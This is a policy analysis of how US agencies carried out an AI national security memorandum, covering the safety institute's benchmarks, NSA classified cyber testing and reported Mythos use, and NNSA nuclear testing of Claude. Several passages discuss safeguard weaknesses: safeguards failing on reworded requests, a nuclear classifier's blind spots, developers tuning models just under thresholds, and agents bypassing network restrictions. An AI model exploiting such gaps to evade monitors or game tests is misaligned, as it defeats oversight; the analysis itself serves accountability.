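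The focus on misuse also leaves out other dangers. The White House had asked for guidance on risks to "safety, security, and trustworthiness", which would include accidents and models that behave dangerously without being told to. The institute explicitly excluded accidents, and advice about malicious users does little to address a model that evades human control, one of the dangers in the definition of a dual-use model.

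Federal agencies that release their own biological or chemical models were supposed to adopt the institute's safety guidance, but only after its "publication". The final version is missing, so if a draft does not count as publication, that duty never began.

The guidance gets a grade of "partly done." The institute published a substantial draft more than three months before the deadline, but the memorandum required it to "issue" guidance, which means publishing a finished document. If the institute published a final version before the rescission, the grade would rise to "done late."

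### Benchmarks for general capabilities

The institute had to develop or recommend benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding, general reasoning and any other abilities it thought relevant to national security. The closest thing it had published by April 2025 was the appendix on measurement in its second draft, which is about misuse. In the appendix, the institute sorted tests by setting, from plain questions to tasks on a computer or in a laboratory, and by grading method. A program can check an answer against a key, an expert can judge it against a rubric, or the tester can check what the model achieved, such as whether its software passed a set of tests. The institute named MMLU and GPQA as examples of widely used benchmarks but did not recommend them for measuring general ability.

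In early 2026, NIST published guidance on the statistical validity of benchmark results and asked for comments on automated benchmarking, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. In an automated benchmark, a program puts the questions to the model and grades the answers, so testers can easily repeat the test. Statistical validity matters because chance affects every score, and in the institute's 2024 tests many gaps between models were too small to rank them.

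In March 2026 the institute also began working with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, on ways to test models before agencies use them. GSA wanted clearer and more consistent tests for USAi, its AI platform for federal employees. Agencies still had to choose their own models, as the memorandum required, but they could now get the institute's help with testing methods.

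Two further NIST projects came after Trump rescinded the memorandum. In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary testing programme for AI developers (NIST, 2026). NIST keeps the test data in a closed environment, so developers can't train their models on it. It scores every model on the same data with the same measures, so developers can see how their models compare with others. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* (2026), the first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A different division of NIST runs the programme, so it would not have counted as the institute's work even if it had started earlier.

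The other project, the TEVV-Athlon, is a four-stage method that helps organisations design tests for their own needs. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published a draft in August and took comments until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Results from these tailored tests will be harder to compare between organisations than results from a standard benchmark.

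### DualChem

In February 2025, the institute signed a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI. The partnership's first benchmark appeared on 28 October 2026. Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Specialists from the institute and other agencies helped decide what the benchmark should cover and how to classify its questions.

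DualChem has 600 questions, which chemists wrote and PhD-level reviewers checked. They cover designing molecules, making and purifying them, checking the results, and managing information. Each question could come from an honest researcher or from someone planning harm. Most safety benchmarks instead use openly harmful requests that a model can easily recognise. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

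*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reported results for more than 30 models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% on their own and about 48% with a model's help. Because 48% is close to what the average model scored alone, some participants may simply have passed on the model's answers, though doing so would still be useful to someone with bad intentions.

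Models often recognised that a question could be dangerous but answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of each question's danger also agreed only weakly with the experts'.

These results do not show that a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Still, DualChem measures whether answers about sensitive chemistry are right, which neither of the institute's published 2024 reports did. Scale has a commercial interest in DualChem's success because it hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields. DualChem came nearly five months after the rescission, too late to count towards the memorandum's task.

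### Published tests of Chinese models

The institute used benchmarks to compare Chinese models with American ones. Trump's AI Action Plan told it to study leading Chinese models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of whether they repeated Communist Party talking points or censored their answers. The institute published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025 and one of DeepSeek's V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. According to Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, the first evaluation reported significant security vulnerabilities. He thought the findings would help businesses avoid unsafe products.

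This kind of test is easier to arrange than a pre-release test because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Outsiders can check much of the work by downloading V4 Pro and rerunning the nine public benchmarks, though they cannot repeat the institute's own benchmark without its questions.

The results warrant caution because the institute was judging foreign competitors for a government that wants American companies to win. The public benchmarks limit how far that could have distorted the scores. They offer less protection against bias in what the institute chose to test, and the White House had told it in advance to look for propaganda and censorship.

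The benchmark task is graded "partly done" because, by the deadline, the institute had described general testing methods in a draft but had not recommended benchmarks for the four subjects. For its test of V4 Pro a month before the rescission, the institute had developed one benchmark and selected nine others. Choosing benchmarks for one evaluation is not the same as recommending them to everyone, though a more generous reader could call the task done late.

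### The yearly report

The report to the president had to sum up the test findings, including those others had shared with the institute, along with any fixes and the quality of the test methods. The institute had enough material for a first report by July 2025. It had tested three models before their release, and other agencies were supposed to send it their own results. On test methods, it might have repeated the warnings it gave in its second draft of the guidance that good test results may not carry over to the real world, that testers struggle to imitate determined attackers, and that safeguards often break when someone rewords a request.

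The yearly report's grade is "no public evidence." The institute may still have sent one, since nobody had to publish it or announce its arrival. An honest account of weaknesses in unreleased models would also have contained company secrets and perhaps classified findings, so both the institute and the White House had good reasons to keep it private.

The report may not have gone out on time. The deadline fell less than two months after Lutnick renamed the institute and changed its priorities, and the new administration had not asked for the report. But the memorandum was still in force, and officials often complete routine reports under orders they inherit. A mention in congressional testimony or a record released under the Freedom of Information Act could show whether the report met the deadline.

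### The order to stop publishing

Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the institute in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal published its report on 9 June, four days after Trump rescinded the memorandum. All three written tasks had been due at least ten months earlier, so the halt does not excuse any failure to complete them.

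The reported reason was national security. Under Executive Order 14409, officials were building a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Public scores from the institute could have undercut that secrecy, for example by showing attackers which model was best at finding software flaws or by helping them guess where the government had set its classified threshold.

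On 26 June, Budd objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser. He accepted that foreign governments might steal American technology or tamper with AI systems, and he praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that published findings help researchers and companies build better tests, and that the institute had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones. He asked the administration to let the institute work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible".

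Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, raised the conflict with Trump's own policy in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August. Trump's AI Action Plan directed the institute to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", but the institute had reportedly stopped publishing them. The wording gave officials some discretion, but a complete halt is hard to reconcile with the plan.

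The security argument is strongest for unreleased American models, since a report could reveal weaknesses before the developer has fixed them. It is much weaker for Chinese models that anyone can download, because attackers can run the tests themselves. In its second draft, the institute had already advised developers to consider publishing their general methods and their experts' qualifications, while taking more care with detailed threat scenarios, risk estimates and newly discovered routes to a weapon. The government could have applied the same compromise to the institute's own reports.

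Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* treats the halt as part of a wider effort to sideline the institute. In May, before Trump signed the new executive order, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no reason. The order alone therefore cannot explain the loss of openness.

Some public work on testing continued during the halt. NIST launched AITE and published the TEVV-Athlon draft during the summer, and Scale released the DualChem results in October. This work mostly concerned methods or came from a company. ABC News reported in November that the institute had still not published its own findings. The halt had then lasted about five months, and if the institute resumed publishing by early December, it did so in the few weeks after that report.

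## Building classified cyber tests at the NSA

The NSA and the Energy Department shared the earliest testing deadline in the memorandum, 21 February 2025. By then the NSA's AI Security Center had to be able to run classified tests of how much an AI model could help someone attack computer systems. The centre was less than seventeen months old, and its public work had mostly been about protecting AI systems from attackers.

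### The AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, the NSA's outgoing director, announced the centre on 28 September 2023. It became part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies and foreign partners, according to the Associated Press's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). The idea came from a recent study, and the centre brought together AI security work from across the agency, Defense Daily reported in *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*.

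NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, a web page that uses the centre's current name, defines AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". An attacker might corrupt a model's training data, trick it into a harmful action, or get it to reveal private information. Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, described similar priorities in September 2024. He wanted to protect developers' intellectual property and make sure that people used their models properly. The Department of Defense's article on his remarks, *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*, lists "evaluation methodology" among the centre's jobs. The centre was therefore already working on ways to assess AI before Biden signed the memorandum, though mainly to help the armed forces and their suppliers adopt it safely.

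The centre is best known for its guidance. According to the NSA, it released joint guidance in May 2025 on securing the data used to train and run AI systems, and in December the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published principles for using AI in systems that control physical equipment. In subsection (h), the White House had asked the centre for unclassified guidance of this kind. The NSA does not list the centre's head, staff numbers or budget on its web page.

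The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, part of the yearly defence bill, gave the centre a legal footing in December 2024. It required the NSA's director to establish the centre within 90 days, although the centre had already existed for more than a year. The centre was to write guidance against attempts to manipulate AI systems or extract information from them, and to promote secure use of AI by the military, intelligence agencies and defence contractors. The director can't close the centre for three years and must explain any closure to the intelligence committees six months ahead, a protection the institute has never had.

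Congress did not mention testing models for dangerous abilities, but it allowed "such other functions" as the director considers appropriate. That clause is broad enough to cover the testing the memorandum assigned, and it remained in force after Trump rescinded the memorandum.

### What the 120-day task required

The White House told the NSA to "develop the capability to perform rapid systematic classified testing". The agency had to be ready to test models by the deadline, but it did not have to finish testing any particular one by then. Preparing would still have required trained staff, test problems, secure computers powerful enough to run a large model, and an arrangement for getting companies' models onto them. The NSA could have practised on open-weight models without asking anyone's permission.

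The White House did not say how fast "rapid" testing must be, but it gave the Energy Department 30 days for its first evaluation of a model. A similar limit would make sense for the NSA. "Systematic" testing means running the same tests under the same conditions on each model so that officials can compare a new model with older ones, which a single exercise by a few talented hackers would not allow.

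The tests had to cover a model's capacity to "detect, generate, and/or exacerbate offensive cyber threats". Generating a threat could mean finding an unknown software flaw or writing a program to exploit it. Exacerbating one could mean adapting an existing attack to hundreds of new targets. Detecting threats is mostly a defensive skill, but a model that can identify what triggers a network's alarms could also help an intruder avoid them. The "and/or" arguably allowed the NSA to start with only one of the three.

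The White House was more specific, saying the tests should measure how far AI systems, "if misused, could accelerate offensive cyber operations". This is a form of marginal risk, which the institute also stressed in its draft guidance. Faster attacks leave defenders less time to notice an intruder or repair a flaw.

The memorandum has no formula for this. The institute's draft used an example in which a model fully automates one task. Amdahl's law, a standard formula from computer engineering, also covers a model that only speeds a task up:

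speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the operation's time spent on steps the model can help with, and s is how many times faster those steps become. Suppose finding a flaw normally takes 40% of the time, and a model does it ten times as fast. The operation then takes 64% of its original time (60% + 4%), a speed-up of about 1.6. If the model found the flaw instantly, the speed-up would still be only about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.6), because the attackers' other steps would take as long as before.

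A high score on one hacking skill can therefore overstate the danger if a lack of that skill was not what held attackers back. To estimate p, testers need to know how long each step takes in a real operation. The NSA should have unusually good information about this from its own operations and from watching foreign ones. In its test of o1, the institute had to rely on how long teams took in hacking competitions.

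People who could not have carried out the attack without the model are an important group, but speed is a poor measure for them because there is no earlier time to compare with. The words "if misused" also exclude attacks that a model starts on its own, though the institute's unclassified tests were supposed to cover autonomous behaviour.

### What secrecy adds to a test

A public hacking benchmark usually has a known solution, and the target is often a small program built for the exercise. In a classified test, the NSA can copy the layout of a real military network, include flaws that the public doesn't know about, and have the model try the methods of a particular foreign intelligence service. If the questions never leave the agency, developers can't train on them, even by accident.

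Keeping the passing score secret also has advantages. If the government published the level of hacking ability that triggers extra scrutiny, a developer could tune a model to score just below it, and a foreign government would learn what worries American officials.

Tests involving Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, suggest that realistic targets can give officials information about their own networks that public benchmarks cannot. In June 2026, an unnamed US official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had used Mythos in an exercise on highly secure government systems and that it had found vulnerabilities within hours, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

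Secrecy makes the results of this exercise hard to verify. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told a hearing on 11 June that the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He gave General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, as his source. But the unnamed official warned that finding the vulnerabilities did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment, and outside researchers cannot repeat the test to settle the matter.

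A developer whose engineers lack security clearances might not learn which attack its model carried out. The developer could then restrict all security questions, which would frustrate legitimate users, or guess at a narrower fix that might miss the problem.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommends faster security clearances, or one-time briefings, for leading AI companies and researchers. The bill would also have the AI Security Center run a three-year pilot project to share intelligence with developers about foreign theft, sabotage and misuse of AI. It limits the project to developers that supply AI services or infrastructure to the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department, and lets the NSA consider whether they have cleared staff. The project would not guarantee developers access to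 the test results for their own models.

### Official statements about the NSA's tests

There is little official evidence that the NSA finished its task. In late 2024, its specialists helped the institute by reading records of o1's hacking attempts, which shows that the agency had people who could judge a model's work. But that test was unclassified, and the institute ran it. The centre's 2025 guidance is about defending AI systems, and the NSA's page on the centre does not mention classified tests of commercial models.

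In December 2025, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) directed the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by foreign states. It also let the agency work with willing companies and researchers on "artificial intelligence model safety and security" and offer them computing resources. This gave the NSA clearer permission to cooperate with developers while writing the guidance, but it did not require any tests.

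The Senate's bill for 2027 would go further by having the centre offer outside researchers a test-bed for AI security work, including testing models before release. The House Intelligence Committee said in July 2026 that its version would "codify and expand" the centre's role. The test-bed proposal is only weak evidence that the NSA lacked tests of its own, because the test-bed would serve outsiders and lawmakers do not always know what an agency can already do.

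The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, gave the clearest public statement on the agency's access to models in August 2026, two months after Trump rescinded the memorandum. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported him saying that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and that leading developers were having many conversations about it. He did not name the companies or disclose whether any of them had supplied an unreleased model. "Access" could mean anything from buying a chatbot subscription to running a model on the agency's own secure computers and testing it for weeks.

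By then, Trump had ordered national security agencies to create classified tests of AI models' hacking ability under Executive Order 14409. A capability finished in February 2025 would have given the NSA much of what it needed. Trump may have issued the new order because the earlier work had fallen short, or only because he wanted tests suited to a new purpose, deciding which models the government should review before release.

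### Reports from unnamed sources

Journalists have described much closer contact between the NSA and frontier models, mostly since spring 2026. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. This was awkward for the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA and had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses. Two days later, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) said the institute was reportedly testing Mythos too, while CISA, which helps protect banks and power plants, had no access.

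The Financial Times reported in June that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. TechRepublic's more cautious account of the same reporting, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, says the NSA started with its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and was exploring offensive uses. It says it was unclear whether anyone had used the model in a live operation.

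In August, current and former officials told the New York Times that the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks. They said it was also assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Defense One. That assessment is close to what the memorandum asked for, because it measures how much a model could help a skilled attacker against real targets.

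VandeHei (2026) made the boldest claim on 6 December, writing in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not identify the models or explain what "rejected" meant, given that developers take part voluntarily.

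Together, these reports make it likely that by late 2026 the NSA could run serious cyber tests on frontier models. They provide much less evidence of what it could do in February 2025. Using a model to search for flaws is also different from having a repeatable test of how dangerous each new model would be in someone else's hands.

The 120-day task therefore gets "no public evidence". The reported Mythos exercise is the best argument for "partly done", but it seems to have been mainly a test of the government's networks, and the public accounts do not describe a systematic way of comparing models. Even if the NSA finished on time, it had good reasons not to say so. A statement or testimony from 2025 that its tests were ready could change the grade.

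### New duties under NSPM-11

Trump gave the centre a different job when he replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House directed the NSA's director, acting through the centre, and the heads of the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence community to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" by 3 October. The partnerships were meant to help protect advanced American AI from threats including malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its model on a better model's answers.

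Under this clause, the partners "may" run joint red-team exercises, share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, and improve the security of data centres. A company could therefore have a partnership without ever submitting a model for a test of dangerous abilities.

Under another clause, Trump assigned the Defense Department, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence to develop standard methods of testing AI for national security, also within 120 days. The director could give the work to the centre, but the clause does not name it. The White House's science adviser and the national cyber director were to review the methods before any publication. The methods were to include, in particular, ways to verify and maintain high-security AI systems, which mostly concerns software the government itself relies on. Executive Order 14409 separately covers how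 much a criminal could do with the same model.

NSPM-11 could also make testing harder, because it requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, for example by keeping the power to switch off a system that the military depends on. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", so the NSA could keep testing a company's models while the Pentagon cut its other ties with that company.

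There are some public signs that the NSA is carrying out this work. Kosiba's remarks in August show that the agency was talking to developers well before the deadline. On 20 October, seventeen days after the deadline, the centre, the institute, CISA and others published ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing (NSA, 2026). The practices cover cases in which an AI agent does something its user did not intend, such as bypassing network restrictions or breaking into another system. They should make tests safer to run, but they are not a standard method for measuring what a model can do.

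These signs do not confirm that the agencies met either deadline. The partnerships did not have to be public, and the agencies could have submitted the test methods on time and kept them classified.

### Whether an intelligence agency should be the tester

The main argument for the NSA is its skill. VandeHei argues that no other federal agency has the expertise and staff to red-team the best models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work in the compound around the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, and some of their best tools are highly classified. VandeHei may underrate the institute, which has tested frontier models since 2024, but it cannot match the NSA's knowledge of secret networks and foreign hackers.

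His account of the encryption scare strengthens the argument. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the institute that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly out of fear that China would steal it, though it is unclear whether all three did. The NSA was well placed to judge how serious the problem was because it makes and breaks codes.

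The objection is that the NSA also attacks foreign networks. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the agency can tell the manufacturer, which helps protect the software's users, or keep quiet and use the flaw against an adversary. The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would have the NSA's director assess whether the process can identify weaknesses involving AI, even though the agency has a stake in the outcome.

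A similar conflict arises over the models themselves, because the more useful a model is for hacking, the more dangerous it is to release and the more the NSA may want it. The conflict is more than theoretical, given the reported work on offensive uses of Mythos. NSPM-11 adds to it by calling for the best models to reach national security staff "without delay". The NSA might delay a public release while it has the model to itself, or be lenient with a developer whose cooperation it needs.

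Defenders of the NSA can reply that its offensive experience makes its tests realistic, and that the agency also has to protect American networks from the same models. The encryption case partly supports them. The NSA had an obvious interest in keeping a code-breaking advance quiet, yet in December it publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, sooner than the companies expected. But the private discussions had been going on since the summer, and the public learned of the problem only when the agency and the companies chose to disclose it.

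Secrecy is harder to excuse. VandeHei compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thought the handling of the encryption risk was smart. Companies normally know a regulator's rules and can challenge its decisions in court. A developer that shelves a model after a private conversation with the NSA may have no formal decision to challenge, and its competitors cannot learn from the case. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The same standard should apply to the tests that clear models for release.

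Congress can inspect classified work, but that check depends on how well its committees function. Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich said they voted against the 2027 intelligence bill partly because the process had not allowed necessary debate on certain classified activities. They did not say whether any of those activities involved AI.

Cleared specialists from the institute or a national laboratory could provide some independent scrutiny of the NSA's secret tests by running them on the same model and comparing the results, without publishing the questions. The memorandum's requirement that the NSA build its tests "in coordination with" the institute would have made this easier, but NSPM-11 has no equivalent requirement.

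## Testing for nuclear, chemical and biological risks at the Energy Department

The Energy Department had the same deadline as the NSA, 21 February 2025. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons, had already been testing Anthropic's Claude models since April 2024, six months before Biden signed the memorandum. Work on chemical and biological threats was less advanced, so for those threats Biden asked first for a plan and then for a pilot project.

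### Why nuclear risk went to the Energy Department

Biden gave the institute the lead on unclassified testing of models before release for every major risk except nuclear. The exception follows from the Atomic Energy Act. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or using that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

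Unlike most government secrets, Restricted Data is classified without an official deciding to classify it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that information only has to fit the definition, and it need not come from the government or government research. A model could therefore produce Restricted Data even if its training data contained no secrets, for instance by combining published physics with its own calculations.

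A company's engineers cannot mark a model's answers themselves, and if a specialist with clearance told outsiders which answers were right, each mark would reveal some classified information. Eight yes-or-no marks can identify one value among 256, since each can halve the remaining possibilities. The answer key, many of the questions and some of the scores therefore have to stay in a secure facility.

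When OpenAI tested o1, it had nine nuclear and radiological specialists question a version of the model that it had not trained to refuse. The specialists used only unclassified, though potentially sensitive, information. A test like this can show that a model knows a lot of nuclear science, but not whether an answer matches a classified design.

The Act also makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A company whose model reveals a secret by accident has no such intent, but officials would still want to stop it happening again. The White House allowed for this in the memorandum by requiring the department to recommend, in its yearly report, any action needed to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data.

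### What the NNSA had to build

The NNSA was to work closely with the institute and the NSA on its testing capability. Moving models into secure facilities was probably the hardest part to arrange. The NNSA could download an open-weight model and copy it onto a classified network. For a private model, the developer had to agree to let the model, its most valuable property, run on computers that most of its staff could not use. The developer and the government would also need to agree on who could copy the weights, how long the government could keep them and what the company would learn about the results. If testers fine-tuned a model on secret material, the new copy might contain Restricted Data, and the NNSA probably couldn't return it to the company.

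If the answer key to an automated test is secret, the grading program and any second AI model that helps with grading must also run inside the secure facility. The memorandum called for regular updates to these tests. The tests would need them because once most models answer a set of questions correctly, the set can no longer be used to tell a dangerous model from an ordinary one.

Human testers' expertise can mislead them about how much a model would help a beginner. A weapons designer knows which question to ask next and can spot a useful sentence in a page of errors, so the designer may get more out of a model than a beginner would. The designer may also dismiss a basic explanation that a beginner would find very helpful. A good test would include people with different levels of knowledge, but few people without a nuclear background hold the necessary clearances.

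### The 30-day clock

The first evaluations were due by 22 April 2025, and their 30-day limit started only when the NNSA had the model "at an appropriate classification level".

Suppose a developer had agreed on 3 March 2025 to supply a model, and the NNSA had it running on a suitable classified computer on 17 March. The two weeks of paperwork and copying would not have counted, so the 30 days would have run from 17 March to 16 April, six days before the main deadline of 22 April. If setup had taken until 7 April, the 30 days would have run to 7 May, but the main deadline would have left the testers only 15 days.

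In the first case, the department would have had until 16 May to share its results with the institute. Neither limit depended on the developer's launch date, so the company could have released the model on 1 April, during the tests, without anyone breaking the rules.

Thirty days is enough time to run thousands of automated questions and have experts follow up on the worrying answers, but it is tight if testers must also fine-tune the model and repeat the work. The memorandum required fine-tuning only where appropriate, so the department could have skipped the second round.

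### The tests of Claude

The best-documented nuclear tests are those of Claude. In November 2024, three weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, Anthropic disclosed that NNSA specialists had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April to see whether it could help people develop nuclear weapons. They were also testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run through February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. It had prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon's cloud business.

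The pilot therefore covered most of the 120 days the department had to build its capability. It tested 3.5 Sonnet after Anthropic had released the model in June 2024, but the nuclear task did not require pre-release testing. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive. It told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

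The work continued after Trump took office. Anthropic later wrote that NNSA staff had red-teamed its models in a secure environment for a year before the two started developing safeguards together. That puts the start of the joint development at about April 2025, when the department's first evaluations were due.

The department's budget requests suggest that the work went beyond a single project with one company. In June 2025, the NNSA used the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) to request money to "maintain" a repeatable framework for assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability. The word "maintain" suggests that the framework already existed. The request also included experts for timely evaluations of frontier models' nuclear and radiological "knowledge, capabilities, and implications", the same words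 Biden had used in the memorandum. Trump's officials had kept the task, though they did not say in the request that it came from the memorandum.

The next request, the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, asked for funds to "advance" the framework. It named the Nuclear Threat Science programme as the NNSA's lead for understanding how AI changes the threat from weapons of mass destruction. The programme was to study open and proprietary models and examine how AI tools combined with publicly available computer codes might help an adversary.

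The Department of Energy asked for $152 million more for counterterrorism and counterproliferation in 2027, but the budget figures do not show how much of this money was for AI. Most of the items the department listed concern emergency response, nuclear forensics and facilities.

| Part of the capability | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Secure infrastructure for classified tests | Strong: the NNSA tested Claude in a top secret environment |
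| Tests using Restricted Data | Indirect: the setting would have suited them, but neither side has confirmed their use |
| Automated tests | Indirect: the NNSA described a "scalable, and repeatable" framework in June 2025 |
| Interface for human testers | Indirect: staff red-teamed Claude for a year, so they had some way of questioning it |
| Means of moving private models into secure facilities | Strong for Anthropic, with later evidence for OpenAI |

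The capability task is graded "done on time" because the department only had to "seek to develop" the capability, and a pilot with a frontier model in a top secret setting is clearly a real attempt. The grade would be less certain if Biden had written "shall develop", as he did for the NSA, because the evidence for automated tests dates from four months after the deadline.

The first evaluations are "partly done". The NNSA had tested a frontier model by 22 April 2025, but no public record shows that it finished an evaluation or how long one took. The NNSA spent months testing Claude, but this does not prove that it missed the 30-day limit, since it could have finished a first evaluation quickly and then kept testing.

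The report due to the president on 21 July 2025 gets the grade "no public evidence". In it, the department had to summarise each evaluation from the previous 12 months, recommend any corrections and state whether its test methods were adequate. The department had relevant work to describe, but a document about which models could reveal nuclear secrets would almost certainly be classified.

### The nuclear classifier

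On 21 August 2025, Anthropic announced a safeguard that resulted from the tests: a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. The department was supposed to consider this kind of corrective action in its yearly report, although the memorandum had not called for a classifier.

The main difficulty in building the classifier was that the NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The NNSA therefore drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share with the company. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier and generated artificial conversations to test it. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

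The final test used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. All the errors were missed concerning prompts, so if *h* is the share of prompts that were concerning:

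overall error = 0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73

Nearly three-quarters of the prompts were therefore concerning, which leaves about 80 harmless ones if the total was close to 300. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless prompts could still plausibly flag none in a sample that small. Anthropic was too optimistic when it took the lack of false alarms to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions.

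Even a small false-alarm rate matters because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were about building a weapon, and that the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It would flag nine or ten of the dangerous conversations along with about 1,000 harmless ones, and a person or another system would have to sort through them.

When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by news from the Middle East. A second step, in which another system reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This blind test was useful, but red-teamers write deliberately worrying prompts,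 so it does not show whether the classifier would catch a careful weapons developer trying to sound like a student.

If the NNSA left warning signs off the list because they were too secret to share, the classifier could miss the conversations that would worry a weapons specialist most. More testing at Anthropic can't fix this, but the NNSA could check for it by running the classifier on classified examples inside its own facilities.

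The classifier monitors what people ask, so it does not replace the memorandum's tests, which measure what a model can tell them. A company with an excellent classifier might still not know whether its next model had learned something dangerous. The classifier also works only when people use Claude through Anthropic's systems. It would not prevent misuse of a stolen copy of the model, or of an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer.

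Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it. The forum has a group working on common threat models, tests and safeguards for nuclear risk. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the forum will publish the group's material only after experts have reviewed it, because publications on the subject could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it.

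### Other developers, and the break with Anthropic

Public accounts of the department's work with OpenAI mostly describe using its models. Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the department's weapons laboratories, said in January 2025 that it had earlier worked with OpenAI on AI safety and had assessed o1's reasoning. It had also agreed to use OpenAI's models on a classified system. NNSA (2025) announced that by August the laboratory's Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's latest reasoning models on a classified network. This shows that the department could bring a second company's models into a secure facility, which the memorandum had asked for. But the announced purpose was to speed up national security research, and using a model for research does not test how much it would help an enemy.

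On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over the company's safeguards, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The Energy Department began reviewing all its existing contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology, Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. It is unclear whether nuclear-risk testing under their partnership stopped.

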